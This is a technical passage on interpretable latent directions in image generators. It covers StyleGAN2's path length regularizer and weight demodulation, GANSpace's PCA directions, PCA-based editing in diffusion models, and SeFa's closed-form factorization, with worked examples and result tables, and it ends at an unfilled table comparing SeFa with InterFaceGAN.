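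The penalty also pushes the singular values only weakly towards equality, because the dimension is high. With 512 equal singular values, the lengths measured at one code vary by about 3.1 per cent. If half the singular values were zero and the other half equal, the lengths would vary by only about 4.4 per cent, adding about 0.001a² to the penalty. If the typical length varied by 20 per cent from one code to another, the penalty would increase by 0.04a². The penalty therefore mainly keeps the overall size of the Jacobian similar across W, and does much less to reduce differences between directions at a single code.

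### Isometry and straight lines in W

Suppose training succeeded completely and all singular values equalled 1 everywhere. If a point moves through W along a curve u(t), the image changes at the rate J(u(t))u′(t), which then has the same length as u′(t). Integrating over t shows that the path through image space is exactly as long as the curve in W. Because this holds for every curve, the map from W to images is an isometry.

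Straight lines in W therefore become geodesics, the shortest paths between two images that stay within the set of images the generator can make. A straight line between the codes of two faces would then give the morph with the smallest total change in pixel values. The regularizer discourages paths between similar images from passing through very different ones, as they may without this constraint.

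But the penalty doesn't determine which direction belongs to which factor. Let R be a rotation of W, replace the synthesis network g(w) with g(Rw), and let the mapping network output R⁻¹w in place of w. The generator still makes the same images. Its new Jacobian is JR, and since (JR)ᵀy = Rᵀ(Jᵀy) has the same length as Jᵀy, the penalty is also the same.

In the example where W had one axis for hair length and one for masculinity, a 45-degree rotation would make each axis a mixture of the two. Each factor would still have its own straight direction, but the penalty does not favor the original axes. The size of the change can't identify the factors' directions either, because with equal singular values every direction changes the image by the same amount.

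Unlike the PPL metric, the penalty discourages a stretched or sheared W. Under an isometry, the angle between two directions in W equals the angle between the pixel changes they cause, so directions for two factors are perpendicular only if their pixel changes are. Ageing a face and adding glasses both alter pixels around the eyes, so their directions may not be perpendicular, and an exact isometry could even prevent them from being so.

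Isometry also does not imply that a direction has the same effect on every image. For example, the generator g(t) = (cos t, sin t), with one latent number t and two pixels, is an isometry because its Jacobian has length 1 everywhere. A small positive step in t brightens the second pixel at t = 0 but darkens the first at t = π/2, leaving the other pixel almost unchanged in each case. Similarly, a step along one direction in a regularized generator could change every image by the same amount but age one face and turn another. Isometry therefore does not explain why many directions do work across faces.

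Karras and colleagues consider it unclear whether an exactly isometric generator could represent the images of interest. W is flat, and a flat space can't always be mapped onto a curved one without distortion. A sheet of paper, for example, can be rolled into a cylinder without stretching, but it can't be wrapped smoothly around a ball. Theorems about recovering factors without labels also assume isometry, but only together with other conditions.

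### Weight demodulation and skip connections

StyleGAN2 changed several other parts of the generator, and two of these changes also lowered PPL.

Weight demodulation replaces AdaIN, which caused a visible flaw. Most images from the first StyleGAN contained a blob resembling a water droplet, and even when the blob was hard to see, it was present in the feature maps from a resolution of 64 × 64 upwards. Karras and colleagues think the blob allowed the generator to get around the normalization. AdaIN divides each map by its standard deviation, which removes information about how strong the maps are relative to each other, but a single extreme value can dominate the standard deviation. In a map of 100 positions with values of about ±1, one value of 100 raises the standard deviation to about 10, so normalization shrinks all the other contrasts about tenfold. The generator could thus control the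 strength of a map by adjusting one spike. The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalization.

Removing normalization altogether would have made style mixing by scale impossible, because a style can amplify some feature maps tenfold or more, which would disrupt later layers. Demodulation counteracts this amplification by adjusting the convolution weights. The style first multiplies the weights for each input map i by a scale sᵢ. Demodulation then divides all the weights that lead to one output map by the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an output map depends on two input maps with weights 1 and 2, and the style's scales are 3 and 2. The scaled weights are 3 and 4, the square root of the sum of their squares is 5, and the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both scales would give the same result, so the style controls the proportions between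 the input maps but not the overall strength of the output.

This calculation would restore a standard deviation of 1 if the input maps were independent and had unit standard deviation. It does not use the actual contents of the maps, so a spike no longer affects the scaling. StyleGAN2's styles also have no offsets, because Karras and colleagues found that adjusting the standard deviation was enough.

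StyleGAN2 added skip connections to the generator when it dropped progressive growing, a training method that starts with small images and later adds layers for higher resolutions. The layers at each resolution now produce their own colour image, and the generator enlarges these images and adds them together. With StyleGAN2's final discriminator, the skip connections reduced PPL from 269 to 125 on the FFHQ portraits and from 802 to 471 on cars. PPL also fell with both of the other discriminators tested.

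### What the regularizer contributed

Karras and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured FID and PPL on FFHQ and on LSUN Car, a set of 893,000 car photographs. Lower values of both metrics are better.

| Generator | FFHQ: FID | FFHQ: PPL | LSUN Car: FID | LSUN Car: PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 3.27 | 1484.5 |
| + weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 3.04 | 862.4 |
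| + lazy regularization | 4.38 | 158.0 | 2.83 | 981.6 |
| + path length regularization | 4.34 | 122.5 | 3.43 | 651.2 |
| + new architecture, no progressive growing | 3.31 | 124.5 | 3.19 | 471.2 |
| + larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 2.32 | 415.5 |

On FFHQ, the regularizer lowered PPL from 158.0 to 122.5 and left FID almost unchanged. On cars, PPL fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID rose from 2.83 to 3.43. Karras and colleagues see a trade-off between PPL and FID in datasets less structured than FFHQ, whose portraits all show a face in roughly the same position. Later changes to the model more than reversed the rise in FID on cars, so the final StyleGAN2 had a better FID there than any earlier version.

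Weight demodulation also contributed to smoothness, and it lowered PPL more than the regularizer did, by 36.7 compared with 35.5 on FFHQ and by 622.1 compared with 330.4 on cars. Lazy regularization, which was meant only to save computation, lowered PPL by 17.4 on FFHQ and raised it by 119.2 on cars. Each result comes from a single training run, measured ten times, so some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

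The regularizer had a larger effect in the architecture of the final StyleGAN2, though only in experiments that replaced demodulation with spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value. With spectral normalization in both networks, adding the regularizer reduced PPL on FFHQ from 394.9 to 162.6, while FID rose from 3.33 to 3.38. With spectral normalization in the generator alone, PPL fell from 394.4 to 217.1, and FID rose from 3.22 to 3.36. The regularizer clearly makes the generator smoother, but these comparisons don't show that it improves FID.

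PPL figures from the two StyleGAN papers are not directly comparable, because the first paper measured PPL on a crop of the face and the second used the whole image. The original StyleGAN has an FID of 4.40 in both papers, but its endpoint PPL in W is 195.9 in the first paper and 212.1 in the second.

### Measured Jacobians and inversion

Karras and colleagues also measured the singular values of J at random codes, with and without the regularizer. The regularizer made the values more similar but not equal, and its effect was stronger for cars than for faces.

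Kelkar and Anastasio (2021), in *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models*, trained a StyleGAN2 on about 200,000 brain MRI images to help reconstruct scans from incomplete measurements, and measured how much the overall size of its Jacobian varies between codes. Using 100 codes with 100 noise images each, they estimated a mean length of about 80.1 and a spread of about 16.7, or 21 per cent of the mean. If the singular values were even roughly equal, variation between noise images would account for only a small part of this spread, so the generator was far from an exact isometry.

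The figure comes from one generator of brain images and may not hold for faces. Kelkar and Anastasio also worked in the extended space W+ and drew the code for each layer independently, which may produce more variation than giving every layer the same w.

A smoother generator should also make inversion easier, which means finding a code that reproduces a given image. Karras and colleagues started from the average w and adjusted both w and the noise inputs for 1,000 steps to bring the generated image closer to the target. An extra penalty kept the noise inputs random so that they could not store parts of the picture. The search almost perfectly reproduced images that StyleGAN2 had generated. When they ran it on the first StyleGAN's own images, the copies were often reasonably close but differed, particularly in the background. Real photographs changed clearly even with StyleGAN2, so an almost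 perfect copy is good evidence that StyleGAN2 generated the image.

Karras and colleagues credit the regularizer with this improvement. This is plausible, because gradient-based search works better when the image responds evenly to changes in w. However, they compared the first StyleGAN with the complete StyleGAN2, which also differs in its normalization, architecture and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the regularizer's effect.

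Later work still relied on this property. Conmy, Mukherjee and Schönlieb (2021), in *StyleGAN-Induced Data-Driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, chose StyleGAN2 for repairing damaged photographs partly because the regularizer makes the generator easier to invert. They also describe an earlier repair method that treats the Jacobian as the same at every code, and suggest that the regularizer can justify this. That claim is too strong, because even a perfect isometry can have a Jacobian that turns from point to point, as in the cosine and sine example, and the measurements on brain images show that the Jacobian's size also varies.

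### The regularizer and the mapping network in later generators

The trade-off on cars became more serious with more varied data. In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) adapted StyleGAN3 to the thousand categories of ImageNet. They report that StyleGAN3 has path length regularization switched off by default, and that switching it on made training unstable and sometimes caused it to diverge. They still wanted the regularizer because it makes accurate inversion possible, and they avoided the problem by applying it only after the first 200,000 training images.

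StyleGAN-XL kept the mapping network but reduced z from 512 numbers to 64, leaving w at 512. Sauer and colleagues cite an estimate that ImageNet images vary in only about 40 independent ways. They argue that a 512-number input is highly redundant and makes the mapping network's task harder at the start of training. The mapping network trains only during the first stage, on images of 16 × 16 pixels, and stays fixed while later stages add layers for higher resolutions.

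Keeping both devices did not preserve StyleGAN2's ease of editing. Sauer and colleagues found high-quality edits in W noticeably easier to make in StyleGAN2 than in StyleGAN3 or StyleGAN-XL. They attribute this to StyleGAN3's redesigned layers, which make details move correctly with the objects they belong to but somewhat reduce control over the content. Edits in the style space S tended to work better than edits in W.

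R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built in 2025, has neither a mapping network nor path length regularization. They removed both in one step along with other features, so the change in FID doesn't show what either contributed. They wanted to find the minimum that a good generator needs, and they judged the mapping from z to W "not necessary for a minimal working model".

Karras and colleagues valued the regularizer partly because it made training more reliable, but R3GAN gets its stability from its loss function. Its discriminator judges each generated image against a real one, and two penalties limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change around real and generated images. In a small test with 1,000 known kinds of image, training diverged with the kind of loss used in the StyleGAN series, while with R3GAN's loss the generator produced all 1,000 kinds. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing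 R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate embryo images, citing its stability and image quality.

Huang and colleagues list path length regularization, along with style mixing, as an aid to image manipulation. Karras and colleagues had introduced the regularizer mainly to improve image quality. There was little reason to keep it in R3GAN, because other methods kept training stable and image editing was not one of the project's aims.

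## Directions from principal component analysis (GANSpace)

Path length regularization makes steps of equal size in W change the image by similar amounts, but it does not single out any direction. Methods that use labels find only attributes that someone has thought to name. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead used principal component analysis (PCA) to compute a ranked list of directions from the trained generator, and only then looked at what each direction did to the images.

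### Components of W

For StyleGAN, the method has three steps:

1. Draw a million random codes z and compute w = f(z) for each with the mapping network.
2. Compute the principal components of these w. They are 512 perpendicular vectors of length 1, ordered by how widely the codes spread along them, and they form the columns of a matrix V.
3. Edit an image with code w by computing w′ = w + Vx and passing w′ to the synthesis network.

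The list x holds one number per component, and all 512 numbers are zero until a user moves a slider. Härkönen and colleagues number the components from zero, so v₁ is the second component, and setting x₁ = 2 adds 2v₁. The first two steps use only the mapping network and generate no images. They take about two minutes on a good desktop computer.

The same calculation on z would be meaningless. A standard Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction, so its covariance matrix is the identity, and every vector is an eigenvector of the identity. In a finite sample, the variances differ slightly by chance, so PCA would return different directions for each sample.

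The mapping network makes the codes w vary more in some directions than in others. For example, if the network were multiplication by the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the codes w = Az would have covariance AAᵀ, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The first principal component would point along (1, 1), with variance 9, and the second along (1, −1), with variance 1.

However, a wide spread in W does not necessarily mean a large difference between images. One could multiply every w in this example by the inverse of A and undo the multiplication inside the synthesis network. The images would stay the same, but the codes would again be isotropic, and PCA would find no preferred directions. The first StyleGAN's loss function does not rule this out, so the method's success on that model depends on how training happens to scale W.

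StyleGAN2's regularizer strengthens the case for using PCA. If equal steps in W change the image by about equal amounts, the directions in which the codes vary most are also those in which the images vary most, at least in pixel values. The regularizer still permits any rotation of W, but this doesn't change the edits, because the principal components rotate along with the codes.

### Carrying components back to z in BigGAN

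BigGAN has no mapping network, so it has no W. Härkönen and colleagues instead computed the principal components of the features at an early layer and then looked for the directions in Z that produce them.

For one fixed image category, the program draws codes zⱼ and records the features yⱼ that the chosen layer computes from them. PCA gives the mean features μ and the components V, and the position of each sample along the components is xⱼ = Vᵀ(yⱼ − μ). With a fresh set of random codes, the program then finds, for each component k, the latent direction

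uₖ = arg min Σⱼ ‖uₖxⱼᵏ − zⱼ‖²,

where xⱼᵏ is the k-th entry of xⱼ. This is ordinary linear regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives uₖ = Σⱼ xⱼᵏzⱼ / Σⱼ (xⱼᵏ)², an average of the codes weighted by their positions along the component.

For example, if the four codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have positions 2, 1, −2 and −1, the weighted sum of the codes is (4, 2) and the sum of the squared positions is 10, so u = (0.4, 0.2). These positions follow x = 2z₁ + z₂, so adding u to any code raises x by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which is one unit along the component. Edits then work as in StyleGAN, with z′ = z + Ux, where the columns of U are the directions uₖ.

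In BigGAN, the best results came from the first linear layer, the earliest point where the distribution is no longer isotropic. Later layers gave less useful controls. The full calculation took about an hour and a half. Closed-form factorization (SeFa) obtains such directions from a linear layer's weights alone.

The components hardly depended on the category. Those computed from pictures of huskies matched the components of other categories in the cases tested, and component 6 controlled zoom in all of them. However, the meaning of later components could vary by category. A direction that made images bluer suggested winter in some categories and night in others.

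### Layer-wise edits

Many of the leading components change several attributes at once. In a StyleGAN2 trained on the FFHQ portraits, v₀ mainly changes apparent gender, but v₁ changes both apparent gender and head rotation.

Applying a component at only some of StyleGAN's layers can split such mixtures. Every layer receives its own copy of w, so one can add the component to some copies and leave the others unchanged. Härkönen and colleagues write E(vᵢ, j-k) for an edit along component vᵢ at only layers j to k, again counting from zero. E(v₁, 0-2) moves along v₁ at the first three layers and produces a nearly pure rotation of the head, with much less change in gender and identity.

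Restricting edits to certain layers also separated other mixed effects. Component v₄ changes lighting, age and hairstyle, but E(v₄, 5-17) leaves the early layers untouched and changes mainly the lighting. Later components gave quite specific edits, such as E(v₁₀, 7-8) for hair colour and E(v₁₁, 0-4) for the height of the hair above the forehead.

Applying a principal component to only some of StyleGAN's layers can separate the attributes it changes, because the layers already divide the image by scale, as Karras and colleagues had shown by mixing styles. A component that changes both pose and finer features can therefore be restricted to the layers that control one or the other. Choosing layers cannot separate two attributes that the same layers control.

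BigGAN can be edited in a similar way, since its later layers also receive z directly and can be given different codes. Edits restricted to certain layers controlled the lushness of foliage, the time of day and the cloudiness of the sky. However, BigGAN was trained without mixing regularization, and Härkönen and colleagues judged its layers to be more entangled than StyleGAN's.

### What the components contain

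In every generator that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to layout and viewpoint. The rest changed the object's appearance, the background and details. For FFHQ, the geometric changes were rotations, all within the first three components. No component shifted the face sideways, because the portraits in that collection are carefully aligned.

GANSpace tested how many components matter by taking random latent codes and removing everything outside the first K components. With K = 100, the images kept nearly all the overall features of the face, and the other 412 components made only small adjustments to shape and tone. The first 100 components hold 85 per cent of the variance, the first 200 hold 92.5 per cent and the first 400 hold 98.5 per cent. If variance were equal in every direction, 100 of the 512 components would hold about 20 per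 cent.

Härkönen and colleagues tested the components on images of cats. When they fixed a latent code's first eight principal coordinates and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while the fur and background changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the appearance stayed the same. As a control, they repeated the test in a basis of random directions. Fixing eight of those coordinates left almost everything free to change, and randomising eight changed almost nothing.

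Part of this contrast arises because the first eight principal components account for far more of the variance than eight random directions, which account on average for only 8/512, or 1.6 per cent. A control with equal variance would have been fairer. But the difference in variance alone doesn't explain why pose separates from appearance. The separation was less clean in aligned datasets, where the leading components changed identity as well as geometry.

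Härkönen and colleagues then found that the distribution of w along each principal component had a single peak and looked close to Gaussian, with some asymmetry visible on a logarithmic scale. The mapping network could have produced almost any shape, including separate clusters for faces with and without glasses.

The coordinates were also nearly independent. PCA guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property, so Härkönen and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of coordinates. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one coordinate reveals about the other. It was at most 0.3 bits, while the entropies of the coordinates were between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. The measurement covers only pairs and could miss dependence among three or more coordinates.

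These findings are in tension with Karras and colleagues' argument that W can leave gaps where the training data lack a combination of attributes. StyleGAN2's W turned out to be only a slightly distorted Gaussian, at least along its principal components, so it is unlikely to have large gaps.

### Correlations and forbidden combinations

Restricting edits to certain layers left some entanglements, many of which seem to come from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car moved it into woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suspect this reflects the backgrounds in car advertising. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. At the male extreme of the gender edit, a microphone tended to appear in front of the person.

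Other edits worked on some images but not others. The wrinkles edit, E(v₂₀, 6), aged adult faces but did almost nothing to a child's. Make-up and lipstick edits worked on female-looking faces but had little or no effect on male-looking ones. When Härkönen and colleagues combined the gender direction with one for age, they could produce every combination except a "masculine child".

Like the other coordinates, x₀ and x₁₈ should be nearly independent, so codes that combine masculinity with youth must occur in W, at least at moderate strength. The synthesis network turns these codes into some other face instead of the missing child. It therefore seems to handle some of the missing combinations, although the mapping network was expected to do this. The evidence is limited because the pictures cover shifts of only up to 3 in the gender coordinate, and few training codes lie at the extremes of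 both coordinates.

These couplings are defects for someone who wants to edit photographs, but they also make the method useful for examining a generator, because they expose biases that would be hard to notice in random samples. It may be impossible to tell from the pictures alone whether a coupling comes from the data or from the way PCA mixes causes.

Edits that are too strong also produce unrealistic images, and the limit depends on the component. The first ten or so components gave realistic images only within about 2 standard deviations of the average. The edit for face roundness, E(v₃₇, 0-4), worked up to 20 standard deviations, probably because the codes spread much less along the later components, so a standard deviation there is a shorter step.

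### How much of the work people do

Härkönen and colleagues compared their edits with those from two methods that need supervision: Jahanian and colleagues' method, which zooms and shifts images in BigGAN, and Shen and colleagues' method, which changes facial attributes in StyleGAN. Some pairs of edits looked almost the same. The GANSpace edit was sometimes slightly more entangled, for instance when it also removed a microphone or altered the hair, and occasionally less entangled.

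All of this evidence is side-by-side images. The paper does not measure how strongly an edit changes its target or how much else it changes. A user study comparing the method with SeFa came later. The selection also favours GANSpace, because a person searched the components and layer ranges by hand for the closest match to each supervised edit.

That search can be long, because a generator with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components allow more than 87,000 edits. Härkönen and colleagues built a program for exploring these edits with sliders, in which the user chooses the layers, watches the result and types in a name. GANSpace is unsupervised in that computing the components requires no labels, but someone must then decide which edits are worth keeping and what they mean. This is much less work than labelling thousands of images, and it can turn up edits that nobody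 would have thought to look for.

### Principal components in diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images. They start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. The starting noise is isotropic, so PCA would fail on it for the same reason it fails in Z. Diffusion models also have no W to use instead, so researchers have had to compute the components elsewhere.

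In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied principal component analysis to values from the middle of the denoising network. The network, a U-Net, shrinks the image to an 8 × 8 grid with 512 feature maps before enlarging it again. The values at this bottleneck across all denoising steps are called h-space. Haas and colleagues generated many portraits, computed the principal components separately for each step, and joined the j-th components of all steps into one editing direction.

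Several principal components controlled pose, gender, age or smiling. Steps of the same length in random directions barely changed the image, and larger steps soon ruined it. But most components made global changes. The smile was the only local edit Haas and colleagues observed, and they found no component for closing the eyes. For local edits like this, they used the singular vectors of the Jacobian at a single image. The components were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms, which suggests that the method benefits from the alignment of images in face datasets.

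Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, worked with models that generate images from text. For a prompt such as "picture of a monster", their program generates about 5,000 images and passes them to CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. It then computes the principal components vᵢ of the CLIP vectors. These components describe the images but can't be added to a code, so the program trains a small adapter for each one, a low-rank change to the diffusion model's weights. Training minimises

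1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ),

where Δφᵢ is the change in the CLIP vector when adapter i is switched on. Each adapter then works as a slider. Finding 64 of them takes just under two hours on one A100 graphics processor, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the labels from pairs of images.

The main tests used a distilled model, which needs only four denoising steps but produces less varied images. In paired comparisons, people judged image grids made with random sliders more diverse than the plain model's in 72.4 per cent of cases and more useful in 66.0 per cent. Sliders computed from a broad set of prompts lowered the FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the undistilled model's 11.72. Using more than about 40 directions brought little further gain. The sliders therefore recover variety, but these results don't establish whether each one changes a single attribute and leaves the rest alone.

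The components also reflect how CLIP represents images more than how the generator does. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits CLIP's biases. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that it can miss variation that CLIP represents poorly, and they take their directions from the diffusion model itself. Their program generates two images from the same prompt and computes how the embedding of one word would have to change to move the first image towards the second. This gives a gradient of the form Jᵀd, where J is the Jacobian of the predicted image with respect to the embedding and d is proportional to the difference between the images. PCA on 10,000 such gradients yields the directions.

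Skierś and colleagues tested this on a small model with known factors, trained on drawings of squares, triangles and circles. The squares varied only in colour, the triangles in colour and size, and the circles in colour, size and position. For each shape, the space spanned by the leading components covered between 94 and 97 per cent of the true space of variation. This is better evidence than selected pictures, but it concerns the space as a whole, so each component could still mix size with colour.

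They also replaced PCA with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each gradient from a few directions in a large learned set. These directions need not be perpendicular. With directions from the distilled model, the autoencoder gave a lower FID than PCA for all five concepts tested. For "person", the FID was 38.90 with the autoencoder, 47.35 with PCA and 41.52 with SliderSpace. In ratings by a vision-language model, the PCA version also changed background and style slightly more than SliderSpace did. The method used to find directions therefore matters as well as the source of the data, and PCA may be a weak point.

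Other uses of PCA have also produced entangled directions like those Härkönen and colleagues saw in GANs. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) applied PCA to the weights of many models, each adapted to one person's face. The first three components mixed age, gender and facial hair, so the researchers used labelled classifiers to separate them. In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained a diffusion model conditioned on features from a separate image encoder and applied PCA to those features. Some components changed the hair or the forehead, but the authors found them less disentangled and less interpretable than GANSpace's.

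Restricting where a direction acts still helps keep edits local. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) studied an encoder that describes a person's face by a set of vectors, many of which correspond to a region such as the eyes or lips. To find the vectors for the lips, they pasted different lips onto a few photographs and recorded which vectors changed most. Editing all the vectors together suited global changes of identity, while directions within a chosen subset made local changes, much as directions limited to a range of layers do in StyleGAN.

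A common complaint is still that directions must be interpreted after they are found. *SCALEX* (2025) criticises PCA and Jacobian methods for relying on manual inspection, and *RankT2I* (2026) objects that SliderSpace is slow and needs labels after discovery. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) avoids a new search in the diffusion model by starting from interpretable directions in StyleGAN's style space S. It maps them to curved paths in h-space, so the GAN separates the attributes and the diffusion model generates the image.

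## Directions from the generator's weights (SeFa)

GANSpace ranks directions by how widely latent codes spread along them, so it must first sample many codes. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) proposed SeFa (semantic factorization), which needs neither samples nor further training. It computes directions from the weights of a trained generator by finding the eigenvectors of a single matrix, which takes less than a second.

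### The largest change in the first layer

In most GANs, the generator first applies an affine map to the latent code,

y = Az + b,

where the matrix A and the vector b are learned weights. Moving the code by αn changes the result to

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn.

The added term αAn does not depend on z, so at this stage an edit is the same for every image. From this, Shen and Zhou infer that A should hold the essential information about how the images vary. A direction with An = 0 leaves y unchanged and so cannot alter the image. They look for the opposite, the unit vector n that makes An as long as possible:

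maximise ‖An‖² subject to ‖n‖ = 1.

Because ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives AᵀAn = λn. Every solution is therefore an eigenvector of AᵀA, and its eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖². The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), this eigenvector points along (1, 1) and has eigenvalue 9, so a step of length 1 moves y a distance of 3.

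To find k directions, Shen and Zhou maximise the sum of ‖An₁‖² to ‖Anₖ‖², but their printed constraint only fixes the length of each vector. k copies of the top eigenvector solve the problem as written, but they give only one direction. In the example, two copies score 9 + 9 = 18, while the two different eigenvectors score 9 + 1 = 10. Shen and Zhou get distinct directions because they choose the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues as a separate step. Choosing the directions one at a time, with each perpendicular to those before it, would give the same list.

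### Stacking the styles of several layers

In the Progressive GAN, A is the matrix that turns z into the first feature maps. In StyleGAN, SeFa uses the matrices that turn the intermediate code w into the styles of the layers. The user picks some layers, and SeFa stacks their matrices on top of one another to form a taller matrix with the same number of columns. For two layers with matrices A₁ and A₂, this gives

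‖An‖² = ‖A₁n‖² + ‖A₂n‖²,

which is the total squared change in the chosen styles.

The choice of layers can change the directions SeFa finds. Suppose A₁ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, A₂ has 1 and 3, and all other entries are zero. The top direction is the first axis if we use only the first layer, and the second axis if we use only the second. Using both layers gives AᵀA diagonal entries of 5 and 10, so the top direction is the second axis. GANSpace, by contrast, computes one set of components for W and then applies them to selected layers.

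For cars, Shen and Zhou found that layers 0 and 1 mostly controlled rotation, layers 2 to 5 the shape, and later layers the colour. Style mixing had shown the same division by scale. BigGAN feeds its code both to the first feature maps and to later layers, so SeFa can use the weight matrices from either place. As with GANSpace, a person still has to look at each direction and name it, and Shen and Zhou built a slider interface for this.

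### When SeFa and GANSpace agree

Suppose W has two coordinates, A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the codes have variance 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second. AᵀA is then diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so SeFa picks the first axis, while GANSpace picks the second because the codes vary more along it.

SeFa uses only how much a step of length 1 changes the styles, which depends on A, while GANSpace uses only how far the codes spread. A typical code lies 1 from the average along the first axis, which changes the styles by 3. Along the second axis it lies 4 from the average, which changes the styles by 4, so GANSpace's axis accounts for more of the variation in the styles. If the second variance were 4 instead of 16, GANSpace would still pick the second axis, but a typical code would change the styles by only 2 along it, and SeFa's axis would account for more of the variation.

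StyleGAN2's path length regularizer favours GANSpace's criterion, since it pushes the generator to change the image equally for equal steps in W. If it fully succeeded, the length of An would not indicate how much the image changes, because the later layers would have to compensate for differences in that length.

SeFa and GANSpace give the same directions when the latent code is isotropic and GANSpace uses the features of the first linear layer, as Härkönen and colleagues did for BigGAN. Let n₁, n₂, … be SeFa's directions, let σₖ = ‖Anₖ‖, and assume that the σₖ are distinct and positive. Let z have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

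1. The features y = Az + b have covariance AAᵀ. Its eigenvectors are pₖ = Anₖ/σₖ, with variances σₖ², so GANSpace's components come in the same order as SeFa's directions.
2. The position of a sample along component k is xₖ = pₖ · (y − b) = σₖ(nₖ · z).
3. GANSpace's regression divides the average of xₖz, which is σₖnₖ, by the average of xₖ², which is σₖ². The result is nₖ/σₖ, which is SeFa's direction with a different length.

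The earlier regression example, in which x = 2z₁ + z₂ gave the latent direction (0.4, 0.2), fits this result. There, A is the single row (2, 1), SeFa's direction is (2, 1)/√5, and σ is √5, so dividing SeFa's direction by σ gives (0.4, 0.2). In this setting, GANSpace uses a large sample to estimate a direction that can be computed exactly from the weights.

Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, make a similar comparison, arguing that SeFa is roughly PCA on the rows of A because the covariance matrix of the rows resembles AᵀA. But PCA first subtracts the average row, which can change the top direction. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), subtracting the average leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the top direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The approximation is good only if the average weight in each column is close to zero.

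Zhang and Schomaker also applied SeFa, GANSpace and PCA of the weights to DiverGAN, which generates images from text descriptions. GANSpace used 10,000 samples from the first dense layer. In the images shown for the first four components, the three methods gave almost the same edits, though the sign was occasionally reversed. They conclude that the methods typically agree when GANSpace has enough samples. The derivation above supports this for an isotropic code and the first linear layer, but not for StyleGAN's W. In the example with variances 1 and 16, more samples would not remove the disagreement.

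### SeFa against GANSpace

Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on the first StyleGAN, trained on the FFHQ portraits.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Re-scoring (higher is better) | Preferred by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 7.43 | 0.33 | 41% |
| SeFa | 7.36 | 0.38 | 59% |

Re-scoring means running an attribute detector on images before and after an edit and recording the change in its score. For the last column, users looked at 2,000 edits and judged which method changed a given attribute better. Shen and Zhou give little weight to the FIDs because both methods use the same generator and edit by the same formula. In their sample pictures, SeFa also preserved identity and skin colour better when turning a head.

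The other two differences favour SeFa but are modest. Shen and Zhou don't report the step sizes or the variation between repeated measurements, and a longer step alone can raise the re-scoring figure. That figure also doesn't show how much the edits changed other attributes.

*Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) compared the first ten directions from both methods on StyleGAN2, using the official code with its default settings. Both methods changed gender, age and glasses, but they also altered the background or position at the same time. The paper used this comparison to promote a rival method, but the entanglement is consistent with what Härkönen and colleagues saw in their own leading components.

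### How many directions have a meaning

Shen and Zhou asked 10 annotators to judge SeFa's directions on five StyleGAN-type generators. They edited 2,000 images per dataset using the top 50 directions from each of three groups of layers. They report two counts for each group, written as a fraction.

| Dataset | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12/12 | 26/26 | 38/50 |
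| Cats | 14/15 | 21/28 | 47/50 |
| Cars | 10/10 | 16/22 | 22/34 |
| Churches | 15/15 | 18/26 | 48/50 |
| Streetscapes | 9/9 | 12/18 | 15/36 |

The caption seems to swap the definitions of the numerator and denominator. According to the caption, the numerator counts directions that cause an obvious change and the denominator counts those with a clear meaning. For the later layers of the anime generator, that would mean all 50 directions had a clear meaning but only 38 visibly changed the picture. More likely, all 50 changed the picture and 38 had a clear meaning.

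On this reading, only 61 of the 250 directions from the first two layers caused an obvious change, but 60 of those 61 were meaningful. In the last group, 220 of 250 caused an obvious change, and 170 of those were meaningful. The streetscape generator did worst. In its later layers, 21 of the 36 visible changes had no clear meaning. The study did not test random directions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the success comes from SeFa's ranking.

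### SeFa against InterFaceGAN

Yujun Shen and Bolei Zhou had also worked on InterFaceGAN, the earlier method that fits directions to labelled attributes. They compared it with SeFa on the Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, again using 2,000 images and an attribute detector. Each row below shows how moving along one direction changed four scores.

| Direction | Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses |
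|---|---|---|---|---|---|
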